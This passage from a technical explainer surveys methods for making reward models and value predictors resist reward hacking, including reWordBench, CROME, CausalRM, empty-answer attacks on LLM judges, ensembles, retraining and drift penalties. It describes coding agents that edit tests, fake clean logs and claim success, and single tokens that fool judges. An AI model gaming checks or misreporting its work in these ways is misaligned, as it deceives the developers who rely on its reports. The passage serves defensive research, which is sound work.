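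Each exploit recorded as a success is a false label that pushes a value predictor to learn what fools the checker. Deleting these attempts removes that pressure, but it helps less when the predictor relies on correlates of the outcome, as in the invented example.

Deleting known exploits may be enough when the developers can check the intended outcome exactly, the environment has few loopholes, and the agent isn't trained against the predictor. A developer might meet the last condition by using the predictor only to choose among a few attempts, which leaves fewer chances to select one that the predictor wrongly rates highly.

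Deleting known exploits makes sense for an agent that imitates demonstrations, because it should not see them as examples of good work. But a value predictor needs examples of bad work as well as good, so it is better to keep the exploits in its data and label them as failures.

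## Training predictors to ignore surface features

A developer can keep known exploits in the data as failures, but someone has to find each exploit first. Other methods try to change which features the predictor relies on, so that it also gives low scores to exploits nobody has found. Researchers have tested most of these methods on reward models for chatbot answers, not on value predictors.

### Training on altered copies

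In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward models depend on appearance. They took RewardBench, which gives a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and altered the text in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as adding typos, paraphrasing, or, in coding problems, putting the comment "# bad" after every line of both answers. All the leading reward models they tested became less accurate. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the better answer always shows its result in a box and the worse one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy in one case from over 95% to 73%.

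They then trained a reward model of their own on rated chatbot answers. For each prompt $x$ and answer $y$ with rating $s$, a language model wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, and training minimized

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\alpha$ was 10. The second term penalizes any difference in score between an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained without the second term.

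| Category | Original text, ordinary training | Original text, with paraphrases | Altered text, ordinary training | Altered text, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The model trained with paraphrases also lost less accuracy on kinds of alteration it had never seen. But it was 2 to 6 points less accurate on the original text, and on safety prompts it was less accurate on both original and altered text.

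Training a predictor to ignore surface features makes it give an exploit and a reworded copy the same score, but that score can still be high. To lower it, the predictor also needs training pairs in which the appearance stays the same and the quality changes.

### Changing the quality of an answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces CROME, a four-step method that adds such pairs to about 60,000 preferences from AI feedback on chatbot answers.

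1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality.
2. The same model rewrites an answer so that one attribute gets better or worse, and tries to leave everything else alone. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The developer takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the correct label is a tie, whatever their length, format or tone.
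4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and only those it gets wrong or is unsure about go into the training data.

For a tied pair whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It is smallest when $\Delta$ is 0.

The third step swaps in an unrelated question and leaves both answers unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues also tried making tied pairs by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's quality while keeping its original style. The rewrites did best on reWordBench, and the unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The researchers prefer the unrelated questions because a rewrite meant to change only quality can also change style, and one meant to change only style can also change content.

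The table gives the accuracy of three reward models built on the same 9-billion-parameter language model. RRM is an earlier method that also adds mismatched questions and answers. Wu and colleagues had not released their benchmark, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the description.

| Reward model | Held-out pairs from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench (rebuilt) |
|---|---|---|---|
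| Ordinary training | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

The three models are almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy differs by up to 13 points when the text changes.

CROME generated roughly ten rewrites per original example, and its final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original. The quality of the rewrites also matters. When a weaker model wrote them, accuracy on reWordBench was 67.9%.

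The reward model trained with CROME still had errors that could be exploited by selecting high-scoring answers. Srivastava and colleagues gave a chatbot harmful prompts, sampled $N$ answers to each and kept the one the reward model rated highest. As $N$ increased from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from 32.2% to 39.4% with CROME and from 32.8% to 42.1% with ordinary training, so CROME reduced the increase but did not eliminate it.

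Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions, training on quality edits recovers the true reward even when there are many irrelevant features. One condition is that quality does not affect the irrelevant features. Coding attempts violate it, because a working fix leads to a clean log and a confident claim. They leave open whether CROME protects against entirely new kinds of irrelevant feature.

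### Separating features inside the model

CausalRM, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, needs no edited answers. An ordinary reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers $h$ and computes the score from all of them. CausalRM first compresses $h$ into two shorter lists, $z_c$ for features that determine quality and $z_n$ for the rest, and training applies four pressures:

- The score depends only on $z_c$ and has to match human preferences.
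- A penalty limits how much information each list carries.
- The two lists together have to be enough to reconstruct $h$.
- A second scorer tries to predict the preference from $z_n$, and the compression step learns to make that scorer fail.

To test the method, Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and before 30% of both in the test data, so the phrase correlated with preference only in training. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, and CausalRM's from 72.3% to 70.6%. Two methods that were given the feature to suppress in advance reached only about 67%.

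CausalRM also did better on mathematics. When Yang and colleagues changed the final answer of a correct solution to a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the solution's score in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. A language model trained against CausalRM solved 74.0% of the problems in the main test sets, compared with 67.8% for one trained against the ordinary reward model. CausalRM took 6.5 hours to train, and the ordinary reward model took 6.2.

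It is less clear why this works. The planted phrase helps to predict the preference in the training data, so the fourth pressure should push it out of $z_n$. The reconstruction term favors storing it in $z_c$, where it can affect the score. Yang and colleagues prove that the right separation can be recovered, but the proof assumes several environments in which only the irrelevant features vary, and the training loss has no term for environments. Their ablations suggest that the information penalties matter most. Accuracy on the planted-phrase test fell by 24.6 points without either penalty and by 3.3 points without the second scorer.

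The method also assumes that a feature is either relevant or irrelevant in every case. An honest fix that corrects a wrong test is a counterexample, because editing the test is part of the work.

### Adding fooling answers as failures

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that compares an answer with a reference answer and replies YES or NO. They wanted it to reject answers with no content, such as a single colon or the word "Solution", which many judges accept.

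The training set combined 160,000 labelled examples with 20,000 new ones. Each new example was the first sentence of a language model's solution to a problem, labelled NO. That sentence usually just announces what the model will do. The test used ten other empty answers, including punctuation marks, a blank space and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table shows how often three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model accepted these answers across five sets of questions.

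| Verifier | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Before any verifier training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on those and the 20,000 empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on correctly labelled answers. Adding failures to the training data removed most of the remaining errors, almost all of them on one set of general questions, and the improvement generalized from English sentences to punctuation and other languages. The verifier's agreement with human judgements hardly changed (0.90 against 0.91, where 1 is perfect).

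All the test answers were empty, though, like the ones in training, whereas an exploit that rewrites a test and reports success contains plenty of text. Zhao and colleagues recommend studying closing phrases that suggest the model has checked its own work, the kind of claim that matters in coding.

### From chatbot answers to coding attempts

CROME and CausalRM learned from preferences, Wu and colleagues' model from ratings, and Zhao and colleagues' verifier from a larger model's correctness labels. CausalRM's math pairs come closest to outcome training because each compares a correct solution with an incorrect one. None of these models predicts the outcome of an unfinished attempt.

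Edits that change quality should transfer well, because a developer can check them by running the code. The developer copies a recorded success, breaks the patch in the copy, leaves the rest of the transcript alone, confirms that the official tests now fail, and adds the copy to the data as a failure. The copy has a clean log and a confident claim but no working fix, so it resembles an exploit, and the developer can make it without first discovering a real one.

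In the invented four-feature example, 400 of the 500 successes have a visible patch. Suppose the developer adds a copy of each with the patch removed. For the model that adds up evidence feature by feature, the exploit's odds become

$$0.556 \times 1.59 \times 1.59 \times 1.33 \times 0.225 \approx 0.42,$$

and its score falls from 0.80 to 0.30. The honest failure with only a confident claim scores 0.02, so an agent that can't find the bug still gains from the exploit. The predictor might also learn to notice that the log and the patch no longer match, which wouldn't help against an exploit whose log is consistent with its code.

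Training a predictor to ignore surface features reduces its accuracy more here than in chat. Suppose the developer also adds copies in which test edits, logs and closing claims vary at random while the label stays the same. The predictor learns to ignore those three features and scores both the exploit and the honest failure 0.20. But its accuracy on honest attempts falls from 88% to 80%, because a clean log is real evidence of success when nobody is faking it. In chat, length and tone are poor evidence of quality, so a reward model loses little by ignoring them. The developer also has to list the features to vary, and the correct fix that changes only a wrong test now scores 0.20 too.

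Labelling also takes more work for a predictor that scores every step. An edited attempt that is unfinished has no test result, so someone has to run the agent from that point, probably several times, to find out how it ends.

### Withholding inputs

A simpler method is to leave out a misleading input. The patch-only verifier in R2E-Gym did not read the agent's commentary, and it chose correct attempts less often than the verifier that read everything. In the four-feature example, removing the closing claim lowers the exploit's score only from 0.80 to 0.69 and the predictor's accuracy from 88% to 87%. Both changes are small because the clean log and the test edit remain.

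Zhao and colleagues found a much larger effect when they withheld the question from the judge, leaving only the answer and the reference. A 72-billion-parameter general-purpose judge went from accepting 87.6% of empty answers to accepting none on grade-school mathematics, and from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general questions. They recommend the change only for mathematics, because a judge often needs the question to assess other answers.

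An agent in training can also move its claims to an input the predictor still reads, such as code comments or script output.

### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several predictors, often by taking the lowest, and helps only against errors that the members don't share. In Choudhury's text game, the members probably made many of the same errors.

The four-feature example shows why. Suppose five predictors each learn the pass rate for every combination of features from their own sample of 1,000 honest attempts. Their scores for the exploit would vary by about 0.05 around 0.80, and the lowest of the five would be about 0.74 on average. The scores stay high because in every sample, most attempts that look like the exploit succeeded. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

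Ensemble members with different inputs should disagree more usefully. A predictor that sees only whether a patch is visible gives the exploit 0.20, so the lower of its score and the full predictor's is 0.20 instead of 0.80. R2E-Gym's hybrid verifier gets a similar benefit by combining a learned score with tests that actually run.

Asking one judge several times is weaker still, because a majority vote amplifies whatever error the judge usually makes. If a judge accepts a bad answer 70% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts it 84% of the time. Zhao and colleagues tested five votes only in combination with a prompt that asked the judge to reason first, so the effect of voting alone is unknown. The rate of accepted empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for a large model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for a small one.

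### Retraining on the agent's latest runs

Retraining gives the predictor data on whatever the agent has started to do, without anyone having to identify the new behavior first. Choudhury's agent improved over three rounds of retraining in a game where the success signal was always correct. In coding, the new labels come from the same checking procedure that the exploit may fool, so they may mark the exploit as a success.

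The earlier example of an agent that can't fix a bug shows the difference. The agent starts with exploits in 1% of its attempts, and the drift penalty has weight $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose that after each round the developer records 1,000 new attempts and refits a predictor that learns the pass rate for each combination of features. The table gives the share of attempts that are exploits, assuming the score for an honest failure stays at 0.03.

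| After round | Predictor never refitted | Refitted, checker catches the exploit | Refitted, checker passes the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 18% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 51% | 14% | 63% |

Retraining on wrong labels is worse than leaving the predictor alone, because each exploit is added to the data as another success. If the labels are right, retraining slows the exploit but doesn't reverse it within three rounds, because the 49 honest successes with the same features keep the score above 0.03.

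As exploits accumulate in the training data, the predictor's score for them approaches the share that the checker passes. If the checker catches nine in ten, the score approaches 0.10, and the agent still does better by exploiting than by failing honestly. Retraining therefore can't push the score below the checker's error rate on that exploit.

### Limiting drift

A penalty for drift keeps the agent close to behaviour that the predictor has data on. Choudhury's method penalises distance from the previous agent, so small changes can add up over the rounds.

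A developer could instead measure the distance from the original agent. At the optimum, the odds of the exploit relative to an honest failure then grow by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta Q/\beta}$ over all of training, where $\Delta Q$ is the difference between their scores. With $\beta = 0.5$, the exploit rises from 1% to 4.5% and stays there.

The same limit holds back honest improvement. On a bug that the agent fixes in 5% of attempts, with a good fix scored at 0.92, the share of fixes can rise only to about 24%. The limit also depends on how often the agent exploited initially. If it already used the exploit in 20% of attempts, that share can still reach 54%.
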